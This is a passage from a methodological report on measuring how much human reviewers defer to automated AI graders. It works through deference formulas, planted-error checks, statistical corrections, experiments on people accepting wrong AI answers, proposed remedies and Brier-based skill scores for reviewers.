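The other solution is a blind arm, which lets the designer use real mistakes. Suppose that blind reviewers agree with the grader on a share B of the items, simply by reaching the same grade. Reviewers who can see the verdicts would also agree at rate B whenever they judge for themselves, so their overall agreement is

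A = d + (1 − d)B

which gives

d = (A − B) / (1 − B)

This formula does not contain a, so it does not matter whether people judge some items better than others. It also works for any number of grades. In the example of the reviewer who never defers, blind reviewers would also accept 30 percent of the planted errors, so d would be zero.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same quantity from decision theory, defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. In the formula, 1 − B is the share of items on which reviewers would have differed from the grader, and A − B is the share on which seeing the grader's verdict led them to agree with it.

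The formula lets us compare studies. In the TREC comparison, NIST assessors agreed with GPT-4o 56 percent of the time without seeing its grade and 72 percent of the time when they could see it. Their deference rate is therefore 0.16 / 0.44, or 36 percent, although the two conditions used different topics.

When the same people grade blind and then review the automated verdicts, only their blind grades count as independent. In *RITE* (2026), a test of how shopping agents cope when their software tools silently return bad data, reviewers could not change their own labels once they had seen the automated ones. They then accepted 84 percent of the automated verdicts on whether the agent had solved the user's task. *RITE* treats this as a sign that people found the verdicts acceptable, not as independent evidence of accuracy.

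### Two reviewers with nearly the same agreement

Suppose a grader is right on 90 percent of items. One reviewer copies 60 percent of its verdicts and judges the rest with 80 percent accuracy. As before, this reviewer accepts 92 percent of correct verdicts and 68 percent of wrong ones. Their overall agreement with the grader is

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.896

An expert who never copies and is right 99 percent of the time agrees with the grader on

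0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

| | Copies 60%, judges with 80% accuracy | Never copies, judges with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement when the grader is 90% accurate** | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| **Agreement when the grader is 70% accurate** | 84.8% | 69.6% |
| **Wrong verdicts caught** | 32% | 99% |

The first reviewer would score slightly higher than the expert on an ordinary agreement check, even though the reviewer misses two thirds of the grader's mistakes and the expert misses almost none. A few dozen planted errors are enough to tell the two apart.

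The second row matters to anyone who monitors a grader over time. Suppose a new version of the grader is right on only 70 percent of items, so it makes three times as many mistakes. The expert's agreement with the grader falls by almost 20 points, which would be hard to miss. The first reviewer's agreement falls by less than five points, which a team could easily attribute to a harder batch of answers.

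### Recovering the grader's accuracy

Once the designer has estimated A1 and A0, they can work back from the reviewers' agreement on ordinary items to the grader's accuracy. If the grader is right on a share g of items, then

agreement = g × A1 + (1 − g) × A0

and therefore

g = (agreement − A0) / (A1 − A0)

For the deferential reviewer, this is (0.896 − 0.68) / (0.92 − 0.68) = 0.216 / 0.24, which gives the correct answer of 90 percent.

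Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate how many of a model's answers are correct when an automated grader sometimes misjudges them. The same algebra can also estimate how many of the grader's verdicts are wrong, with the human reviewer as the imperfect test.

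The weak point is the denominator, A1 − A0, which statisticians call Youden's J. It measures how differently the reviewer treats right and wrong verdicts. In the deference model it equals (1 − d)(2a − 1), so it shrinks as people copy more or judge less accurately. It is 0.98 for the expert and 0.24 for the deferential reviewer. For someone who copies everything, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so their reviews give no information about the grader, however many they complete.

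Dividing by 0.24 multiplies every error by about four. If the deferential reviewer's measured agreement on ordinary items were one point too high, the estimate of the grader's accuracy would be about four points too high. An error in A1 matters about as much. If the sample of correct verdicts gave 0.90 instead of 0.92, the estimate would rise from 90 to 98 percent.

Guo's image study had this problem. The annotator judged that 41 percent of one group of images had a wrong label. Since the annotator had caught only 10 of the 14 wrong labels among the controls, Guo divided 41 percent by 10/14 and got 57 percent. With so few controls, the 95 percent interval ran from 40 to 90 percent.

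Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², so halving J doubles the interval's width. He advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, because switching to a different correction method helps only partly. Earlier work in epidemiology found that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

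The correction also assumes that reviewers behave the same way on known-answer items as on ordinary ones. Suppose the planted errors are too easy, and the deferential reviewer accepts only 40 percent of them instead of 68 percent. The estimated deference rate then falls from 0.60 to 0.32 and the grader's estimated accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent, so both the reviewer and the grader look better than they are.

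Studies of automated graders give mixed evidence on how well error rates carry over from one setting to another. Jain and colleagues assumed that each grader's error rates stay the same whichever model's work it marks. They calibrated with human labels for five models and estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 points, whereas the worst single grader had been off by 17.6. But Fiedler found a case where the assumption failed. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one model's calibration to both could make the worse model appear better, with an interval that made this wrong result look certain. A team that changes its grader or moves to a new subject should therefore measure A1 and A0 again.

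### How many planted errors to use

Fifty planted errors are enough to detect heavy deference but not to measure it precisely. A common way to get a 95 percent interval from a small sample is to add two successes and two failures before calculating. If the deferential reviewer accepts 34 of 50 planted errors, the adjusted share is 36/54, or 67 percent, and the interval is

0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 54)

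which runs from 54 to 79 percent. With 136 acceptances out of 200, it runs from 61 to 74 percent. Someone who accepts none of 50 could still have a true rate as high as 9 percent.

The uncertainty is larger for quantities that depend on several estimates. These are the 95 percent intervals for the same reviewer, using the standard large-sample formulas for the last two rows and assuming 1,000 ordinary reviews:

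| | 50 planted errors, 50 correct verdicts | 200 planted errors, 200 correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong verdicts accepted (A0), true value 68%** | 54–79% | 61–74% |
| **Deference rate (d), true value 0.60** | 0.45–0.75 | 0.53–0.67 |
| **Grader's accuracy (g), true value 90%** | 60–100% | 74–100% |

Even with 200 items of each kind, the grader's accuracy remains very uncertain because this reviewer's J is so small. With the expert, 50 of each would be enough to estimate it to within about three points. A team with deferential reviewers will usually gain more by getting them to judge for themselves, or by having them grade blind, than by collecting more data and correcting it.

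The best split between planted errors and correct verdicts depends on what the designer wants to estimate. For this reviewer's deference rate, the most efficient mix is about five planted errors for every three correct verdicts. For the grader's accuracy, it is about five correct verdicts for every planted error, because most ordinary verdicts are right and A1 therefore carries more weight. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of around ten known-answer items of each type and using the results to choose the split for the remaining items.

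All these intervals are calculated as if each decision were independent. If ten reviewers see the same 50 planted errors, they make 500 decisions, but all ten can get the same confusing item wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Pooling also hides differences between people. If six members of a team copy every verdict and four judge every item themselves, the team has the same average deference rate as one where everybody copies 60 percent of the time, but the two teams need different remedies. Estimating individual rates takes more items per person than the square-root rule gives. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who accepts 14 has an interval from 48 to 86 percent. Twenty errors are therefore enough to identify someone who accepts them all, but not to rank reviewers with intermediate rates.

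### When deferring makes the labels better

A high deference rate does not mean that a reviewer is producing bad labels. The deferential reviewer is right 80 percent of the time when working alone. By copying 60 percent of the verdicts of a grader that is right 90 percent of the time, they raise their accuracy to

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

Students labelled German tweets for Beck and colleagues. Suggestions from a fixed model raised the students' accuracy by 20 points and their agreement with the model from roughly 70 to roughly 90 percent. That increase in agreement implies a deference rate of about two thirds.

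But the same copying makes the reviewer a much weaker check on the grader. A reviewer working alone would catch 80 percent of the grader's wrong verdicts, but one who sees those verdicts first catches only 32 percent. A team that only wants good labels might accept this trade-off, but a team that wants to know whether the grader works should not. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the two purposes are increasingly likely to be confused, as more systems have people approve a model's labels and then treat the approved labels as a standard.

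It is also hard to decide whether this reviewer defers too much or too little. Their accuracy of 86 percent is lower than the grader's 90, so they would do better by copying every verdict, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet they accept 68 percent of its mistakes, which suggests they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments on AI advice. They resolve it by distinguishing between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it on the wrong items.

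The second kind can be large. The table below compares four reviewers who are all right 80 percent of the time on their own, with a grader that is right 90 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the grader | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never defers** | 74.0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| **Copies 60% of verdicts at random** | 89.6% | 68% | 86.0% |
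| **Gives way in 60% of disagreements, only when the grader is right** | 89.6% | 20% | 95.6% |
| **Copies everything** | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

The second and third reviewers have the same agreement rate, and both give way in 60 percent of the cases where they would have disagreed with the grader. The third is better at choosing when to give way. No real person could choose perfectly, so 95.6 percent is an upper limit. But people who have some sense of when they are unsure can choose better than at random, and Tejeda and colleagues found that participants in their experiments used the AI's advice quite effectively.

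This selective reviewer violates the simple model's assumption that people are equally likely to copy right and wrong verdicts. The formula d = A1 + A0 − 1 gives a deference rate of 0.17, while the blind-arm formula, applied to all the ordinary items together, gives 0.60. Both calculations are correct, but they average over the items differently.

The designer can avoid the confusion by applying the blind-arm formula separately to correct verdicts and planted errors. The selective reviewer's rate is 0.87 on correct verdicts and zero on planted errors, while the random copier's is 0.60 on both. The rate on planted errors is the one that matters for validating a grader, because it is the chance that a reviewer who would have caught a mistake on their own accepts it after seeing the verdict.

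Even when deference improves the labels, the improvement depends on the grader staying accurate. If the grader's accuracy fell to 70 percent, the random copier's labels would be right only 74 percent of the time, below the 80 percent the copier would get right alone. The copier would still agree with the grader about 85 percent of the time.

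## What experiments with wrong automated verdicts found

Several research teams have deliberately given people wrong answers and said that an AI had produced them. The experiments' settings range from schoolteaching to criminal justice, but none asked people to review an automated grader's verdicts on AI outputs. Participants still had to decide whether to let a wrong machine answer stand, which is nearly the same decision a reviewer faces with a planted error.

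### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check the mark on a student exercise in their own subject. Each teacher saw an exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were right. About half the teachers were randomly assigned an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8. The others got one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. Teachers were also randomly told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. They then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

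The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 alone was 3 points out. The averages were:

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Too lenient (5 instead of 2)** | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12 | −0.12 (about −0.6 to 0.4) |

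For harsh marks, the main estimate is that the AI label widened the gap by 0.302 points, or 22 percent of the 1.386-point gap under a colleague's label. This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' counties, subjects and personal characteristics. The raw means, 1.386 under the colleague's label and 1.586 under the AI label, differ by only 0.20 points, or 14 percent. In a randomised experiment, this kind of adjustment usually makes an estimate more precise without changing it much, so the true effect could well be nearer 0.2 than 0.3.

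For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference. But the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that the label is harmless when the AI is too generous. An analysis of both groups together gives better evidence of an asymmetry, because the label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment measures the effect of the label but not how much teachers deferred in total. Suppose that teachers who saw no suggestion would have missed the fair mark of 8 by half a point on average. A colleague's 5 would then have moved them almost 0.9 points further away, and attributing it to an AI would have added only another 0.2 or 0.3. Comparing the labels would therefore miss most of the deference. The lack of a baseline also makes it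 hard to tell why teachers corrected less of the lenient error than of the harsh one, whoever the mark came from. They may have been deferring or just being kind. Some teachers commented that marking should take account of a pupil's illness or home life.

Two later designs fill this gap. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a trial registered in September 2025, planned to include about 500 teachers who see no AI suggestion and 1,000 who do, and to vary whether the suggestion is right. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) presented the same diagnostic signal to 372 Danish doctors as either an AI prediction or an ordinary test result, and recorded each doctor's decision before and after seeing the signal.

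Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to how competent and responsible teachers thought the AI was. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was close to zero among their counterparts. The differences between groups are less certain because some intervals overlap, but they do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

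Teachers mark work as part of their job, so they are a better stand-in for professional reviewers than most crowdworkers. But each checked only one exercise, in a survey that took about seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents. They also had a list of right and wrong answers, which made the fair mark much easier to work out than the correct grade for a typical AI output. If the result carries over to reviewers of AI outputs, it matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where accepting an overly harsh verdict makes the model look less capable than it is.

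### Which errors people miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task closer to the yes-or-no reviews that many AI evaluations rely on. (This Beck is not the one who studied German tweets.) They had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with the same material. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

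How many workers caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Type of error | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| **Garbled number, such as two confused digits** | 82% |
| **Real number from the wrong year or category of emissions** | about 77% |
| **Number that broke the written rules on what counts** | 31% |

Most of the 69 percent of workers who missed the errors in the last row probably didn't know how to apply the rules, rather than deferring to the AI. There was no blind arm to check this against, but one of the correct figures provides a clue. It came from a BlackBerry report, and judging it required knowing about two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of workers accepted it. Anyone copying the AI would have accepted it, so at most 21 percent could have been copying on that table. By the same reasoning, at most 18 percent were copying when the number was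 garbled. This explanation assumes that workers didn't copy far more on the tables that broke the rules.

The experiment also varied how much effort it took to disagree with the AI. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. These changes roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy, which was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it. The difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. A team that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the requirement did no harm, even though it led workers to catch fewer of the AI's errors. The deference formula would detect the change, because agreement rose on both right and wrong figures.

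This result is directly relevant to *RobustMAD*, whose experts had to write a reason only when they disagreed with GPT-5. Experts who care about the outcome may mind the extra typing less than crowdworkers do. But the *RobustMAD* experts also had hundreds of verdicts to review, and ten tables may have been too few to show how the burden grows with fatigue. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group decide which figures are wrong and another correct them, so that disagreeing takes the first group no extra work.

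The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half the workers and all right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who plants errors, since it suggests that a few early errors do not put reviewers on their guard. However, workers who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Beck, Eckman and colleagues raise the possibility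 that AI researchers, who tend to have favourable views of AI, may overlook more errors than other people when they check automated systems themselves. But AI researchers also know far more than the public about how these systems fail, which a general attitude scale would not measure.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how much looking things up helps people check a verdict. They hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered subjects that few of the freelancers knew much about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimates, researched online for about 20 minutes without AI tools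 and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it. Doing their own research then made them even more confident, including on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Someone who knows no Lojban can reasonably lean toward a model that is right three times in four, but research should on average lower a person's confidence in a false answer if they weigh evidence well. Participants could tell good answers from bad to some extent, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong.

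Participants' written comments suggest that they often went wrong by treating a failure to find anything that contradicted GPT-4 as evidence that it was right. In an unfamiliar field, a short search often turns up no clear contradiction of a wrong answer, because the searcher may not recognise one.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. These did not improve accuracy, as participants who received them answered correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who did not. Specialists later reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39 percent of those research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

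The extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes another ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more, from 50 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Among participants who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions, the standard deviation was 4 points, and scores clustered around the 75 percent that a person would get by accepting every answer. The two highest scorers among the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Seeing the answers seems to have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but this evidence is only suggestive because the group of ten was small and the researchers had recruited it separately.

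The freelancers are a fair model for reviewers who check work beyond their own expertise, such as a generalist approving grades on graduate-level chemistry, but a poor one for specialists. Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker when expert judges find the material easier to evaluate.

### Whether the person or the system judges first

Everyone in the freelancers' experiment gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. This is only limited evidence against having people judge first, a popular remedy for deference, because these participants were little better than chance before they got help, and people who are guessing have no real opinion to stick to.

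Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of order directly, using easier material. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain assessed defendants in three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements, which either all pointed toward guilt or all pointed toward innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements.

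One group saw the AI's rating first and chose whether to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and chose whether to confirm or modify it. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability. The results for the case in which the AI was wrong were:

| | AI first | Person first |
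|---|---|---|
| **Correct in their own judgment, without the AI's rating on screen** | 37% | 66% |
| **Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating** | 34% | 43% |
| **Ended with the AI's wrong rating** | 20% | 14% |

Before seeing the AI's mistake, 66 percent of the people who judged first were correct, much better than the 34 percent among those who did not judge first. After seeing it, their share fell to 43 percent, which is not significantly better than 34 percent. Judging first gave the researchers a good independent judgment but did little to protect the final decision.

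Overall, only 25 of the 150 people (17 percent) ended with the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 (45 percent) chose "medium", which was neither the AI's rating nor the one that the witnesses supported. The AI's mistake had apparently made them less sure without persuading them. A deference test that counted only accepted errors would miss these people. When reviewers check scores on a scale, the designer should therefore also record how far they move a planted wrong score, as Goulas and colleagues did with the teachers' marks.

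In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. They rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen it gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The final decisions, made with the AI's rating in view, were again similar. Of those who had judged first, 31 percent got all three wrongly rated cases right, compared with 30 percent of those who had not.

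In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's rating first were more likely to judge both of the other cases correctly (63 percent, against 35 percent). This advantage was not significant in the larger experiment.

In the group that saw the AI's verdict first, only one in five people ended with its wrong rating in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, and about one in four did so at least once in the second. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates these results when it cites them as showing that people who see a system's verdict first usually agree with it blindly. The evidence on the effect of order is also more mixed than these two experiments suggest. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues about choosing ingredients, in which people who decided before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and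 followed it less often.

The participants were members of the public who judged invented cases and had nothing at stake. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Those officials reportedly disagree with the system 3.2 percent of the time. That figure can't be compared with the much higher rate at which participants rejected wrong ratings in the laboratory, because it covers all of the system's assessments, including the correct ones. A raw agreement rate between a reviewer and a grader has the same weakness.

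A team that is only testing a grader can avoid this problem by stopping after the blind grades. Judging first is less useful when the revised grade is the final product.

### Designs that might lower deference

Researchers have tested some proposed remedies against wrong AI answers and left others at the stage of suggestions:

| Design | Evidence | Effect on how people handle wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
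| **Judge before seeing the AI's answer** | Two randomised experiments by Agudo and colleagues | No significant improvement in the final decision |
| **Require no extra work for disagreeing** | Randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues | People accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones |
| **Pay for accuracy** | Randomised by Beck, Eckman and colleagues | No consistent effect |
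| **Supply AI-written research questions** | Randomised by Recchia and colleagues | No improvement |
| **Show arguments for both answers** | Randomised in a smaller study in *Confirmation bias* | Higher accuracy, but no overall gain |
| **Pay for each planted error caught** | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |
| **Have people specify the required content first** | Prototype only | Unknown |

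The smaller study of two-sided arguments had 192 participants, who each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read an argument for each possible answer, written by the model. This group moved less toward the model's answer afterwards and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the researchers had not planned this last comparison, and the group was not significantly more accurate over all the questions. The method would be easy to adapt for grading by showing a reviewer the best case for passing an answer and the best case for failing it, without revealing the grader's verdict. That version would need its own test, because participants in this study could ask the model directly for its answer.

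#### Payment

Paying people to be careful has had little success. Beck, Eckman and colleagues offered half their workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent, but it had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been trying their best on tables they did not understand.

A larger reward didn't remove the problem either. In the second wave of the freelancers' experiment, 39 people could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 for each question they completed. Their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers still rose after they did their research. The experiment can't show whether the money reduced the effect, because everyone in that wave was eligible for the bonus and the researchers also changed some of the instructions.

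In both cases the researchers rewarded accuracy, which people can achieve without scrutinizing the verdicts. When GPT-4 is right on three quarters of the questions, a person who copies every answer earns three quarters of the maximum bonus. That person would earn nothing under the reward that Dietz and colleagues proposed for catching deliberately wrong labels. Reviewers could earn that reward by rejecting everything, however, so a team would also need to deduct something for each correct verdict a reviewer rejects. None of these experiments tried such a scheme.

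#### Explanations and confidence scores

The information shown beside a verdict may matter as much as the order of steps. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate at diagnosis, while correct explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with no explanation. Medical students may be easier to mislead than experienced reviewers. But if graders' explanations have similar effects, showing them would make wrong verdicts harder to catch and help little when the grader is right.

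The grader's confidence can also affect how carefully people review its verdicts. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so people do not always defer too much. But they put in less effort when the AI was confident. Showing a confidence score could therefore make raters less careful in reviewing the mistakes the grader is most confident about, and a team can avoid this risk by hiding the score.

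#### Specifying the content first

A more radical design removes the verdict from the reviewer's task. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype in which a person decides what a good answer has to contain, and a language model only checks which answers contain it. The person reads several systems' answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one, and highlights or notes the information that matters. In an example about the avocado trade, an expert notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime in Mexico. The model turns this note into a question to check against every answer. The expert can edit the wording, and marks the item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

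The expert chooses the criteria before the model acts, so there is no verdict to defer to at that stage. This argument is sensible, but Dietz reports no experiment on whether the prototype lowers deference. The design also leaves some room for deference. The expert approves the model's wording of each item, which is a limited form of reviewing a suggestion. The model then decides which answers contain each item, and somebody still has to check a sample of these automated verdicts. The designer could test this step well with a planted error, showing the expert a claimed match whose quoted passage lacks the required information and recording whether the expert objects.

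The design also works better when an expert can list the criteria in advance. It is much easier to list what a briefing on the avocado trade should include than everything that makes a mathematical proof valid or a reply tactful.

### Reviewers who rarely meet a mistake

In all of these experiments, wrong answers were much more common than they are in ordinary review work. GPT-4 was wrong on 25 percent of the freelancers' questions, the invented AI was wrong in a third of the criminal cases, and the crowdworkers saw wrong figures on four or seven of their ten tables. A professional reviewer may spend hours checking a grader that is wrong 5 or 10 percent of the time, and could become less watchful than any of the participants. Three early errors did not seem to affect the crowdworkers, which is some evidence against this, but their task had only ten items.

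These experiments make some results from professional reviews harder to interpret. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, researchers compared 272 automated verdicts with their own judgment and confirmed 261 of them (96 percent). The other 11 were each off by one step in severity, and none of the disagreements reversed a decision on whether the evidence supported a claim. A very good grader would produce this pattern, but so would a less accurate one whose reviewers could see its verdicts and corrected them only partway, like the people who moved to "medium" in the criminal cases. Planting a few dozen verdicts that were wrong by more than one step would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

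Training may be the most practical remedy for professionals, because they do the same work long enough to benefit from it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a trial that compares teachers who grade without AI, teachers who have AI but no training, and teachers who have AI and are trained to use it. In August 2026, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) also listed simple, low-cost changes to how teachers work with AI among the team's future projects.

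## Scoring reviewers as forecasters, against known answers

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a verdict cannot express doubt, unlike the participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, who could answer "medium". Forecasters express doubt as a probability, which researchers score once the outcome is known.

Known-answer items allow the same approach. The reviewer reads an AI output and the grader's verdict, then states the probability that the output is correct. The designer scores this number against the answer key. The answer is already settled, but the reviewer doesn't know it, so the task feels the same as forecasting. (Where nobody has an answer key, some researchers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's estimates.)

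### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, define it as

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Here o is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a set of items is the average. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

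Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a reviewer believes that an output has a probability p of being correct but reports f. Their expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when f equals p. A reviewer who is 70 percent sure therefore expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest report gives the best expected score.

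Linear scoring, which uses the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, lacks this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that it rewards people for answering 0 or 1 whatever they believe. The reviewer who is 70 percent sure expects to miss by an average of 0.42 when reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 when reporting 1, so a team that used this rule would be training its reviewers to overstate their confidence.

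The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in the same article. It introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, and described it as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index is the same as linear scoring, and the institute conceded the error. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

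### A skill score that puts copying at zero

A reviewer who has seen the grader's verdict could simply repeat it. The score they would get is the copying baseline, which is the grader's own Brier score. The skill score measures how far a reviewer improves on it:

skill = 1 − B(reviewer) / B(grader)

A copier scores 0 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer whose changes make the grader's probabilities worse scores below 0.

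Suppose a grader says 0.9 for each of 100 outputs, and 70 of them are correct. It misses by 0.1 on those 70 and by 0.9 on the other 30, so its Brier score is

(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25

One reviewer keeps the 0.9 on most outputs but drops to 0.3 on 15 of the 30 wrong ones. This reviewer scores

(70 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.142

which is a skill of 0.43. Another reviewer says 0.7 for every output and scores

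(70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21

which is a skill of 0.16.

If everyone gives only right-or-wrong grades, the grades can be treated as probabilities of 1 and 0, and the Brier score is the share that are wrong. The two reviewers discussed earlier agreed with a 90-percent-accurate grader almost equally often, but their skill scores differ widely. The reviewer who copied 60 percent of the grader's verdicts got 14 percent of the grades wrong, compared with the grader's 10 percent, so their skill is −0.4. The expert who never copied got 1 percent wrong, so their skill is 0.9.

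The skill score measures how much a reviewer adds to the grader, not how independent the reviewer is. A reviewer who never copies but is right only 80 percent of the time has a skill of −1 relative to this grader, far below the 0 that a pure copier gets. A score near 0 also doesn't prove copying. If the reviewer who doubted 15 wrong outputs had also dropped to 0.3 on 22 correct ones, the losses would have cancelled nearly all the gains. The designer should therefore also record how far each reviewer moved from the grader's number.

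Reporting the skill score is safer than paying reviewers by it. For example, when the grader rates an output 0.9, its Brier score is 0.01 if the output is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The skill score divides the reviewer's Brier score by the grader's, so if reviewers are paid for skill on that output alone, the same error lowers their score 81 times as much when the output is correct. A reviewer who is 70 percent sure it is correct would then maximize their expected pay by reporting more than 0.99. This distortion shrinks as the number of items grows, but paying for a low Brier score avoids it entirely.

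Comparing reviewers with the grader doesn't change who comes first either. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026), a forecasting company, proves that subtracting a reference score from everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged if they all answered the same questions. Dividing by the reference score also leaves it unchanged. The skill score adds a zero line, which shows whether the best reviewer in a team does better than copying the grader.

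### Calibration and resolution

The reviewer who said 0.7 throughout has positive skill but did not tell any output apart from any other. This reviewer corrected the grader's overconfidence, which helps a team that wants to know how many outputs are correct but not one that wants to know which. A method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates these two abilities by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

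Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

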